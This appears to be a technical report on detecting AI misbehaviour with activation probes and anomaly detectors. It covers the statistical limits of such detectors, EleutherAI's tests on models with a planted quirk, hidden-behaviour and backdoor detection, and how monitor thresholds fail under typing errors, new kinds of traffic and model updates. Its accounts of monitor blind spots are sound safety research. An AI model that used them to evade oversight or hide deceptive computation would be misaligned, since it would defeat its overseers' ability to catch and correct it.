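Researchers disagree about the cause. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected typical sets, and proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is either too low or too high. This worked in several of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of data sets varied greatly from one generative model to another. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) splits the average log likelihood of unfamiliar data Q into two parts:

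average log likelihood = −KL(Q||P0) − entropy of Q

Simple images have low entropy, so they can get a high likelihood despite being far from P0. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead attribute these high likelihoods to errors in the models. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from a collection of animal and vehicle images, however many they drew, so a correct model should give house numbers zero probability.

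Even a perfect model of P0 would not determine which points are anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that density depends on how the data are encoded. Stretching part of the space lowers the density there without changing the information. Under mild conditions, a reversible re-encoding can make the density the same everywhere, so that no point looks improbable relative to the others. The likelihood ratio doesn't have this problem, because re-encoding multiplies p0 and p1 by the same factor. Ranking by low density is the best test against a P1 that is spread evenly over the space, so choosing an encoding amounts to choosing a P1.

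### The price of not knowing the direction

Suppose P0 is the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian above, and misbehaviour adds a fixed shift of length δ to every activation. If developers know the direction of the shift, they can project activations onto it and reach a TPR of 90% at an FPR of one in a million if δ is at least 6.03, as before.

Someone who doesn't know the direction of the shift can still test the squared length of the activation. For benign activations this averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of √(2 · 4,096), or 90.5. For a false positive rate of one in a million, the threshold must be about 4,541, which is 445 above the average. A shift of length δ raises the average by δ². To catch 90% of misbehaviour, the new average must exceed the threshold by about 1.3 standard deviations, so δ² must be about 576 and δ about 24.

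If all directions are equally likely, no other test does better on average, because the likelihood ratio averaged over directions rises with the activation's length. Not knowing P1 therefore means the developers need a shift four times as large, which raises the required KL divergence from 18.2 nats to 288.

At δ = 6.03, the known-direction test detects 90% of misbehaving cases, while the length test detects about seven in a million and has an AUROC of 0.61.

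These figures are approximate. In D dimensions, for large D, the required shift is roughly

δ ≈ √6.03 · (2D)^(1/4)

so it doubles when the number of dimensions rises sixteenfold.

| Dimensions tested | Shift needed for TPR 90% at FPR one in a million |
|---|---|
| Direction known | 6.0 |
| 22 | 8.3 |
| 256 | 13 |
| 4,096 | 24 |
| 65,536 | 47 |

Benign activations may vary in far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) re-encoded the activations of Llama 3 8B as 16,384 features and grouped similar safe responses into clusters. Using the features most often active in each cluster, they found that a median of 22 directions accounted for 90% of the cluster's variation. If a detector could be restricted to 22 directions, the required shift would fall to about 8, provided the misbehaviour changed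 the activations in those directions.

### How the main detectors work

**Mahalanobis distance** is the length test adapted to real data, whose coordinates have different spreads and are correlated. Developers compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the benign activations, and score a new activation x by

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the benign mean, in benign standard deviations. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and an uncorrelated one has a standard deviation of 1, moving 10 units from the mean along the first adds as much to the score as moving 1 unit along the second. Estimating an invertible covariance matrix Σ for 4,096 coordinates takes at least 4,097 benign activations, and a stable estimate takes many more. The score suits benign activations that cluster around a single centre, but traffic that mixes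 coding, poetry and medical advice may have many centres.

**Nearest-neighbour methods** can handle benign activations that cluster around many centres. The detector stores the benign activations and measures the distance from each new activation to the closest stored one. A popular version, the local outlier factor, compares how crowded the space is around the new activation with how crowded it is around its neighbours. This stops the detector from flagging every activation in a naturally sparse region.

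**Reconstruction methods** train a network called an autoencoder to encode and then rebuild benign activations. The score is the reconstruction error, which should be higher for activations unlike those the network was trained on. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation using a small number of features from a large dictionary, such as 100 out of 16,384. A detector can use its reconstruction error or look for unusual features among the active ones.

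Chen and colleagues built two detectors on sparse autoencoders. FreqMask-KM clusters benign activations, keeps only the most frequently active features, and adds up the differences between a new activation's features and those of the nearest cluster centre. LearnedMask-LoRA adjusts the autoencoder slightly for each cluster and uses the reconstruction error.

### Checking whether the usual reasons apply

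All these detectors test whether an activation looks unusual. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, proposed testing instead whether the model produced its output for the usual reasons. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In the training data, the diamond stays on camera because it stays in the vault. If a robber replaces it with a perfect fake between two video frames, the model still predicts a diamond on camera, but the usual explanation for that prediction no longer holds.

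Researchers first find an explanation of how the model's weights produce some regular behaviour on trusted data, then test whether the same explanation accounts for the model's output on each new input. ARC notes that a model can process a strange input normally or an ordinary input abnormally. In principle, this method would let a monitor ignore harmless novelty and still catch a model that gives a normal-looking answer as part of a plan to deceive. However, ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation at the time, and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for the relevant behaviour would be impossible.

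*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a more practical method with a similar goal. The method fine-tunes a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations at every layer on benign prompts. These prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the reference model never learns to imitate it. The anomaly score for a new prompt is the remaining difference between the two models' activations. It should be near zero for benign prompts and large when the suspect model runs its hidden computation. A benign prompt unlike any in the training set could also produce a high score, so the method's reliability depends on how varied the training prompts are.

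### Tests on models with a planted quirk

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran some of the most thorough experiments on mechanistic anomaly detection. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions about arithmetic, geography, science and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

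The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The researchers tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each type, and measured how well the scores separated Bob-like prompts from Alice-like ones. Most detection scores fell when the researchers added more names to the data, which had earlier used only Alice and Bob. This suggests the detectors had partly been recognising the name.

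Some detectors used activations directly. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if part of its internal computation were altered. These estimates relate more directly to why the model gave its answer. A variant measures how much such changes would disrupt a probe that predicts the answer.

| Detector | Average AUROC, Mistral 7B | Average AUROC, Llama 3.1 8B |
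|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Disruption of a probe, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, also using unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The averages combine tasks with very different results. With Llama, the best detector for each arithmetic task had an AUROC of 1.00. On city populations, the best reached only 0.58, although Llama had learned the quirk on that task. Johnston and colleagues report no TPR at a fixed FPR. If the scores for normal and anomalous examples followed Gaussians of equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.852 would catch about 20% of anomalies at an FPR of 1%, and about 0.05% at an FPR of one in a million.

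The mechanistic methods did not reliably beat the simpler ones. Results from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers, so these two detectors mostly picked up the same differences. Attribution scores were less closely related to these results and sometimes worked modestly where activation scores were at chance, but simply combining the two kinds of score didn't help. The best predictor of success was the distance between the average Alice-like and Bob-like activations relative to their spread, which fits the Gaussian calculation.

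The detectors also did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. A change in how the model works can therefore trigger an alarm without any visible error. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch such changes, but a detector that responds to Bob-like names could produce the same result.

The detector in the last row of the table benefits from examining many test cases together. It looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also found that scoring whole batches worked better than scoring cases one at a time. The advantage would disappear if anomalies were rare. If half of a batch is shifted by 24 standard deviations along one direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 145, but if one case in 100,000 is shifted, it rises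 only to 1.006.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the Llama results discouraging. Llama's quirks were weaker than Mistral's but still unmistakable, so a model could develop behaviour that matters in practice and that these methods don't reliably detect. Sparse autoencoders and another learned re-encoding of the activations did no better than the Mahalanobis distance, and EleutherAI lowered the priority of the work.

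### Harmful content on newer models

Chen and colleagues report better results, but on an easier target. They collected about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models and recorded the activation at the last token of each response. The unsafe cases were requests for harmful content, hateful language, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. None of these involves a model scheming on its own initiative. For comparison, they trained a linear probe with labelled unsafe examples. The table shows the TPR at an FPR of 5%, averaged over the three types of unsafe case.

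| Model | Supervised probe | LearnedMask-LoRA | FreqMask-KM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 87.6% | 35.9% | 28.7% | 26.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 96.4% | 68.5% | 67.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 90.5% | 45.0% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 58.1% | 42.9% | 45.8% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 94.8% | 71.9% | 53.5% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 64.2% | 26.4% | 64.1% |

The anomaly detectors look much closer to the probe when judged by AUROC. On Llama 3 8B, FreqMask-KM had an AUROC of 0.937 and the probe had 0.972, but the probe caught twice as many unsafe cases at an FPR of 5%. Since the probe succeeded with the same activations, overlap between P0 and P1 can't explain most of the misses.

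No anomaly detector was best on every model. A mixture of Gaussians, which needs no sparse autoencoder, narrowly beat both new methods on Qwen3 and GPT-oss. Restricting FreqMask-KM to frequently active features raised its AUROC on the two largest models, from 0.78 to 0.90 on GPT-oss and from 0.77 to 0.86 on Gemma, but changed it by less than 0.02 on the others.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a detector like FreqMask-KM can learn the benign distribution from a manageable amount of data despite the large number of features. They distinguish this from whether unsafe cases look different from benign ones, which no theorem about benign data alone can establish.

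### Unusual but harmless

An anomaly detector flags unfamiliar data, most of which is harmless. Chen and colleagues measured how much new benign data FreqMask-KM flags. They set its threshold to flag 5% of familiar safe responses, then tested it on two kinds of benign data that were absent from training: 10,042 questions about how everyday situations continue, and 43,835 ordinary requests for help.

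| Model | Share of new benign data flagged |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 92.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 73.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.2% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 12.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.2% |

On four of the six models, the detector flagged most of the new data. A stricter threshold would flag less of it but would also catch less misbehaviour. The illustrative service handles 10 million cases a day. Suppose that one benign case in 1,000 is of a kind the detector hasn't seen, or about 10,000 a day. If the detector flagged 1% of these and no other benign cases, it would raise 100 false alarms a day. At a TPR of 80%, it would raise 80 true alarms a day, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

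The same problem can occur on a smaller scale within familiar traffic. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold flagged 5% of safe responses overall, but among the 98 clusters with at least ten safe responses, it flagged none of them in 71 clusters and more than half in seven.

### What a few labelled examples add

By averaging labelled examples of misbehaviour, developers can estimate the direction that an anomaly detector lacks. In the earlier example of a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, misbehaviour might shift activations by 12, half of what the length test needs. The noise in the average of n labelled examples has a length of about √(4,096/n), so the estimate improves quickly with the first few examples.

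| Labelled positives | TPR at FPR one in a million, shift of 12 |
|---|---|
| 0 (length test) | 0.08% |
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 91% |

The calculation assumes that developers know the benign distribution exactly and that all misbehaviour shifts activations the same way. It helps explain why a few positive examples and plentiful benign data were enough to train a useful probe in the earlier spam and honesty experiments.

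Chen and colleagues instead used labels to correct a trained anomaly detector. They labelled 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new benign data, which tended to fall into different clusters, and used these labels to rescale the scores separately in each cluster. With this correction, and a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe responses, FreqMask-KM flagged at most 4.1% of the new benign data on any model. It caught between 68% and 98% of unsafe cases, compared with 80% to 95% for the supervised probe.

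For Llama 3 8B, one per cent means at least 600 labelled unsafe responses. With only about ten labels of each kind, FreqMask-KM's AUROC on the mixture of familiar, new and unsafe data still rose from between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model, to between 0.73 and 0.89. But the labelled benign examples came from the same two sources as the benign test data. This shows that developers can correct false alarms on a new kind of traffic once they have seen some of it, but a third unfamiliar source might cause false alarms again.

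Labels for one attack can also help against another. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how activations change from each layer to the next and compares the pattern with that of benign inputs. With this detector, an average of 9.4% of backdoor attacks on Llama 3 8B still succeeded. A small neural network trained on labelled attacks, and tested only on types of attack left out of its training, reduced this to 5.6%. Developers who get a model from a supplier they don't trust may have no examples of its triggers, and would then have to rely on the version without labels.

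## Out-of-distribution data and what they do to error rates

A threshold that meets its FPR target on a calibration set keeps to it only while benign traffic comes from the same distribution. Suppose benign traffic moves from P0 to a new distribution P0′, at a total variation distance of η. As with the TV ceiling on detection, the FPR can then rise by at most η:

new FPR ≤ FPR + η

Even a small η can push the FPR far above a strict target. Suppose the target is 0.01%, and 0.1% of benign traffic shifts to inputs the monitor always flags. The FPR becomes 0.999 · 0.01% + 0.1%, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the target. In the illustrative service, where the FPR is eight in a million, the same shift would add 10,000 false alarms a day to the usual 80.

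Other shifts of this size, or larger, do much less harm. If legitimate security work grows from 1% to 3% of traffic and nothing else changes, η can be as high as 0.02, which on its own would allow an FPR of 2%. But no activation has become more than three times as likely as before, so the FPR can at most triple, to 24 in a million. In general, if p0′(x) ≤ B · p0(x) for every activation x, then

new FPR ≤ B · FPR

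The hockey-stick divergence from the section on single activations gives a bound that covers both cases: new FPR ≤ γ · FPR + E_γ(P0′||P0). At γ = 1 this is the TV ceiling. At γ = B the second term is zero, so the new FPR is at most B times the old one. Familiar traffic in new proportions is therefore a mild problem for a strict threshold. A shift is dangerous when it introduces activations that the old traffic almost never produced.

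Likewise, if P1 shifts by a total variation distance of η, the true positive rate can fall by as much as η. P1 can also change in response to the monitor, so a divergence measured today may not hold later.

### Strict thresholds are the most fragile

The whole distribution of benign scores can also shift slightly. The table gives the factor by which the FPR rises, assuming Gaussian scores and an unchanged threshold.

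| Change in benign scores | Target 1% | Target 0.01% | Target one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by half a standard deviation | 3.4 | 6.4 | 11 |
| Spread grows by 20% | 2.6 | 9.7 | 37 |
| Both | 6.4 | 37 | about 200 |

A shift multiplies the false positive rate by a larger factor when the target rate is lower, because the tail of a Gaussian falls off proportionally faster further out. A change in spread has little effect near the centre but a large effect in the tail. Measuring a shift's effect at a false positive rate of 1% will therefore probably understate its effect at one in a million.

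### Limiting what one token can contribute

In 1965 the statistician Peter Huber asked which test is best if most observations come from P0 or P1 but a share ε can come from anywhere. His answer was to clip each observation's likelihood ratio, raising values below a lower limit to that limit and reducing values above an upper limit to that limit, and then combine the ratios as usual.

In the earlier Gaussian example with d = 1, the monitor adds up log likelihood ratios and raises an alarm at 13.8. A single token 15 standard deviations out adds 14.5, which is enough to trigger the alarm. If each token's contribution is capped at 2, triggering the alarm takes evidence from at least seven tokens. The cap loses little evidence here, reducing the average per misbehaving token from 0.5 to 0.47 nats. It would be unsuitable for a model that does its damage in one command, because it would remove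 the evidence needed to detect that command.

Clipping also can't help when whole cases are unusual, rather than single tokens. If a share ε of benign cases could have any activations, they could all have the ones the monitor is most likely to flag. To keep the worst-case FPR at α, the monitor therefore can't flag any activation with probability above α/ε, so its TPR can't exceed α/ε either. If ε is 0.1% and α is one in a million, the monitor detects at most 0.1% of misbehaviour. Real traffic is unlikely to be this bad, but a monitor that guaranteed its FPR for every possible kind of unusual case would detect almost no misbehaviour.

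A recent result on machine-written text gives an exact limit for contamination at the level of tokens. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, suppose that each token of a machine's text has a probability ε of coming from some other source, which may choose it in light of everything written so far. They measure how fast the chance of missing machine text shrinks as the text gets longer, while false alarms also become vanishingly rare. This is a robust version of the error exponent in Stein's lemma. It is zero if

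ε ≥ 1 − e^(−D₀)

and positive otherwise. D₀ is the largest log ratio between the machine's and a human writer's probability for any token in any context, taken for the human writer who makes it smallest.

For example, suppose a language has only two words, and a machine picks the first 60% of the time while a human picks it 50% of the time. The largest ratio of machine to human probability is 1.2, so the limit is 1 − 1/1.2, or one token in six. If an editor replaces a random sixth of the machine's words with the second word, the first word's frequency falls to exactly 50%, and no test can tell the two sources apart, however long the text. Without editing, the KL divergence between the sources is 0.02 nats per token, so by Stein's lemma detection would be nearly certain in a long enough text.

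The optimal test requires knowing ε and the range of human writers, and nobody knows either. Li and colleagues therefore simply set a floor on the token scores of seven existing detectors. With 20% of the machine text replaced by human text at random places, and a target FPR of 5%, this raised the TPR of the Binoculars detector by 27 percentage points. Other gains were often far smaller, such as a median of 2 to 4 points for another detector on a public benchmark. A floor protects detection against misleading tokens, but protecting against false alarms requires a cap on high scores, which these experiments didn't test.

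### When a detector can learn what is unfamiliar

An operator might try to avoid these problems through out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising unfamiliar inputs and treating them separately. The anomaly detectors of the previous section attempt a version of this, but no fixed score works against every P1. A further question is whether an algorithm can at least approach the best performance available to it as the amount of familiar data grows.

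*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies this formally. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the results from error rates to AUROC. The learning algorithm receives n familiar samples and no unfamiliar ones. The task is learnable if, as n grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error achievable by any classifier in a given class, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

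If every pair is allowed, no algorithm can do it, except in trivial classes of classifier, because the familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. Whether to flag an activation that occurs in both depends on how common unfamiliar data are, and familiar samples contain no information about that. An operator who fixes the FPR in advance avoids this problem, since the limit on false alarms settles the trade-off. But the AUROC version of the theorem is also an impossibility result, even though AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar data are. Two kinds of unfamiliar data may overlap with different parts of the familiar data and so require different rankings, and the algorithm has no information about which kind will occur.

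Fang and colleagues prove that out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. This holds for classifiers with a finite VC dimension (a measure of how many arbitrary labellings a class can fit) if any input could turn out to be unfamiliar and the classifiers can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. In this setting, ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

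The positive results need stronger assumptions. If the familiar data come from one of a finite list of distributions, and inputs are bounded, the task is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution, a single classifier must be nearly the best on both the familiar data and every kind of unfamiliar data allowed with it. The assumption of a finite list is realistic, because developers have a finite number of data sets. But the compatibility condition limits what misbehaviour can look like, and developers don't know what it looks like.

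Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on flexibility and let the number of samples depend on the distribution. They found that the task still isn't always learnable when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, which disproved a conjecture from the 2022 paper. It becomes learnable if the two are more than a known distance τ apart, or if they don't overlap and one of them has a density that varies smoothly enough.

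With a gap, a detector can accept everything within τ of a familiar sample and flag the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its FPR falls as samples fill the familiar region. Filling that region can take a very large amount of data. If benign activations spread evenly through a ball of radius 2τ in D dimensions, covering nearly all of it takes at least about 2^D samples. That is 4 million for the 22 directions that Chen and colleagues found in a typical cluster of safe responses, and a number with over 1,200 digits for all 4,096 coordinates. "Learnable" in these theorems means possible with enough data. The gap is also an assumption, and a request for legitimate security work may lie very close to a request for help with an attack.

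### The benchmarks' usual metric

Image researchers usually test out-of-distribution detectors by pairing a familiar data set with an unfamiliar one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do better than the theory predicts because these pairs of data sets have convenient properties, like clear separation between the two.

Besides AUROC, the usual metric in this field is the false positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR), but papers differ on which class counts as positive. If unfamiliar inputs are the positives, the metric is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. If familiar inputs are the positives, the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs, and the metric is the share of unfamiliar ones that it misses. The first version fixes the detection rate and lets the false alarm rate vary,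 but a monitor's operator has to do the opposite. The second version fixes the false alarm rate, but at one in 20 familiar inputs. Chen and colleagues' detection rates in the previous section were measured at the same false alarm rate.

The metric can even favour the detector that catches far less misbehaviour at a very low FPR. Of the earlier pairs of distributions with an AUROC of 0.99, the Gaussian pair scores 5%, and the "hidden" pair, where all misbehaviour looks like the same 2% of benign cases, scores 1.9% (lower is better). With the classes swapped, the hidden pair still scores better, at 0% against 5%. Yet at an FPR of one in a million, the Gaussian pair allows more than 1,000 times as many detections. A good benchmark result on this metric is therefore no evidence that a detector could monitor for rare events.

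### Typing errors

Experiments show how much ordinary shifts can affect probes. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to tell malicious requests from benign ones, using 168,440 texts from 29 public data sets. The probe read one activation of Llama 3.1 8B, at the end of the user's message. They then added an average of about three small typing errors to each test message, such as a letter from a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark.

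| Test messages | AUROC | TPR at FPR 1% | TPR at FPR 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.998 | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| With typing errors | 0.993 | 85.4% | 96.7% |

These rates already allow for a new threshold on the messages with errors, so the twelve-point drop is a loss of separation between the classes that recalibration can't recover. A tiny fall in AUROC can accompany a drop this large. If the two classes' scores were Gaussian with equal spread, the same fall in AUROC would lower the true positive rate from 96% to 87% at a 1% false positive rate, similar to the measured drop. At a false positive rate of one in a million, it would lower the true positive rate from 25% to 9%.

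A wrong letter turned the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but ten tokens later less than 15% of the effect remained. The probe suffered because it read a single activation right next to some of the errors. A small neural network at the same position lost 12.5 points, so the linear form wasn't to blame. David and colleagues compared three repairs:

- Training the probe on messages with random typing errors reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7.
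- Reading the whole message instead of its last token reduced it to 0.5 or less.
- Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, and reading the activation at the end of it, reduced the loss to 0.6. The system then discards the added text, so it doesn't affect the model's reply.

Probes that read the whole message are not always more robust than those that read a single token. When every second word contained an error, a probe that averaged evenly over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while the single-token probe lost 6.9. Probes that gave more weight to informative tokens lost about 4 points.

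### Unfamiliar kinds of text

David and colleagues also tested a shift that, unlike typing errors, can change the subject of the texts. They left out each of the 29 data sets in turn, trained on the other 28 and tested on the one left out. On the seven data sets that contain both malicious and benign texts, the average TPR at an FPR of 1% was only 39% for the linear probe and 46% for the best of five designs, even with a new threshold for each data set. Adding the fixed text after the message raised the linear probe's average TPR to 47%.

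When the threshold was not reset for the new data, false alarm rates varied greatly. The table gives the share of benign texts that each probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5 predicted probability. At that threshold, the probes were over 99% accurate on familiar data.

| Benign data left out of training | Linear, last token | Attention, whole message | Highest scores, whole message |
|---|---|---|---|
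| Conversations with several tool calls | 99.6% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Single tool calls | 92.7% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning tasks | 39.1% | 3.8% | 12.3% |
| Company emails | 25.5% | 34.9% | 13.2% |
| General instructions | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The worst case in the opening arithmetic, where a monitor flags every input of a new kind, is evidently realistic. If conversations with tool calls were new and made up 0.1% of the illustrative service's traffic, the linear probe would flag nearly all of the 10,000 such conversations each day. A much subtler difference can also make a threshold fail, as new user tasks did in Gao's audit of injected instructions.

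In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated what causes such failures. They trained classifiers on one set of benign prompts and one set of malicious prompts, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were about 99% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two new malicious sets.

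Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by having a language model make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions, but only between 0% and 17% when the language model also rephrased them. The classifiers had evidently learned the typical phrasing of the malicious data sets. They also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of safe prompts that contained alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

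Changing the layer didn't help, nor did replacing the classifier with logistic regression or a small neural network. But the same language models, when asked directly, identified 96% or more of the malicious prompts and almost never flagged benign ones. The activations must therefore contain the relevant information at some point in the computation, so overlap between P0 and P1 can't explain the failure.

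Broader training data help keep probes from learning surface patterns. If training data can fix this problem, I think Wang and colleagues go too far in concluding that it is inherent to probing.

With the same Llama 3.1 8B model, their classifiers caught 15% or 42% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench, depending on the training data. The linear probe of David and colleagues, trained on 28 other data sets, caught 96%. On HarmBench, their classifiers caught 8% or 29%, and the linear probe caught 43%. The comparison suggests that narrow training data caused much of the failure, but it is loose because the classifiers differ in other ways too, and 43% is still poor.

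### When the model itself changes

Even if users keep sending the same texts, the activations change when developers update the model. They also change through rounding when a server processes requests in different batches or at a different numerical precision. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), these rounding differences flipped fewer than one verdict in 1,000 for probes that read the prompt. That hardly affects accuracy, but an operator aiming at one false alarm in a million would need to measure flips at the threshold that gives that rate.

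Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for four targets on two small models, froze the probes, and applied them to updated versions of the models. After quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, it fell that much in 43% of cases. When the fine-tuned model was also quantized, the figure was 54%.

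The next table gives median changes over all updates, including the harmless ones.

| Target | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in TPR at FPR 1% | Change in TPR at FPR 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points |
| High-stakes conversations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points |
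| Refusals | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points |

The probe for high-stakes conversations had the largest drop in detection rate at a 1% false positive rate (FPR), although its AUROC fell only slightly. Each test set had at most about 150 benign cases, so a 1% FPR means a single false alarm, and the figures in that column are rough.

Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still in the activations but was represented differently. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, with success defined as recovering half of the lost AUROC or bringing AUROC above 0.70. Another approach is to build the probe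 on relative representations, which describe an activation by its relation to a set of reference examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that one version held up better than standard probes after both quantization and fine-tuning.

All of these results measure repairs by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze the threshold along with the probe. They set it to flag 1% of benign prompts on one public model, then measured the FPR on that model's successor. Across 18 comparisons, the FPR at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes needed attention. Five of the comparisons show the range.

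| Update | AUROC | FPR, new ÷ old | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 0.917 → 0.911 | 17 | 40% → 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | 0.920 → 0.921 | 6.8 | 41% → 68% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 0.916 → 0.916 | 3.2 | 42% → 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruction-tuned | 0.909 → 0.913 | 1.6 | 37% → 43% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% |

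In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. An operator would soon notice that many false alarms. The last row is more worrying because the monitor misses at least twice as much as before while raising fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement.

Changes in the mean and spread of the benign scores explained most of this. In the second batch of tests, they predicted the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of cases. As in the Gaussian table above, the FPR rose by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. In all ten comparisons where the FPR at least doubled, it rose by a smaller factor when the target was 5%. Shire and Kim tested no target below 1%. If the scores in the first row were Gaussian and only their mean had moved, the same update would raise an FPR of one in a million to about 270 in a million.

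Duan's kind of repair did not reliably fix the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two types of map on 27 updates, and both preserved AUROC. But the false positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 for all 27 updates with the more flexible type, and for 13 of them with the type limited to rotations and reflections.

A simpler repair worked better. They ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold from the scores, which brought the average FPR to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it. This needs no new labels, but it restores only the FPR. For the Mistral update in the first row, the TPR was 40% before the update and 35% after the repair. 1,000 prompts were enough only because the target was 1%. To certify an FPR of one in a million again after an update, an operator would have to run about three million stored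 benign cases through the new model, and those cases would still have to resemble current traffic.

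## What deployed monitors show

An operator with real traffic can measure false-alarm rates far below 1%, which few of the probe experiments had enough benign cases to do. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described probes built for deployment. Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect users trying to misuse the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic's are meant to detect users seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Neither company designed its system to catch misconduct by the model itself, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting sabotage or deception.

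### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes that read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a user's input. The probes don't cover the model's reply. The researchers trained them on cyberattack requests labelled by security experts, ordinary traffic, and "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

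Every test set differed from the training data in some way. The ordinary prompts came from a different Google product, and the attacks included known jailbreaks and requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Some prompts contained whole code repositories and averaged over 900,000 tokens. Training on prompts that long would have cost 22 times as much, so the researchers looked for a probe design that would work on them after training only on shorter ones. The probe they selected gives each token a score, takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and uses the highest average.

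| Test set | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
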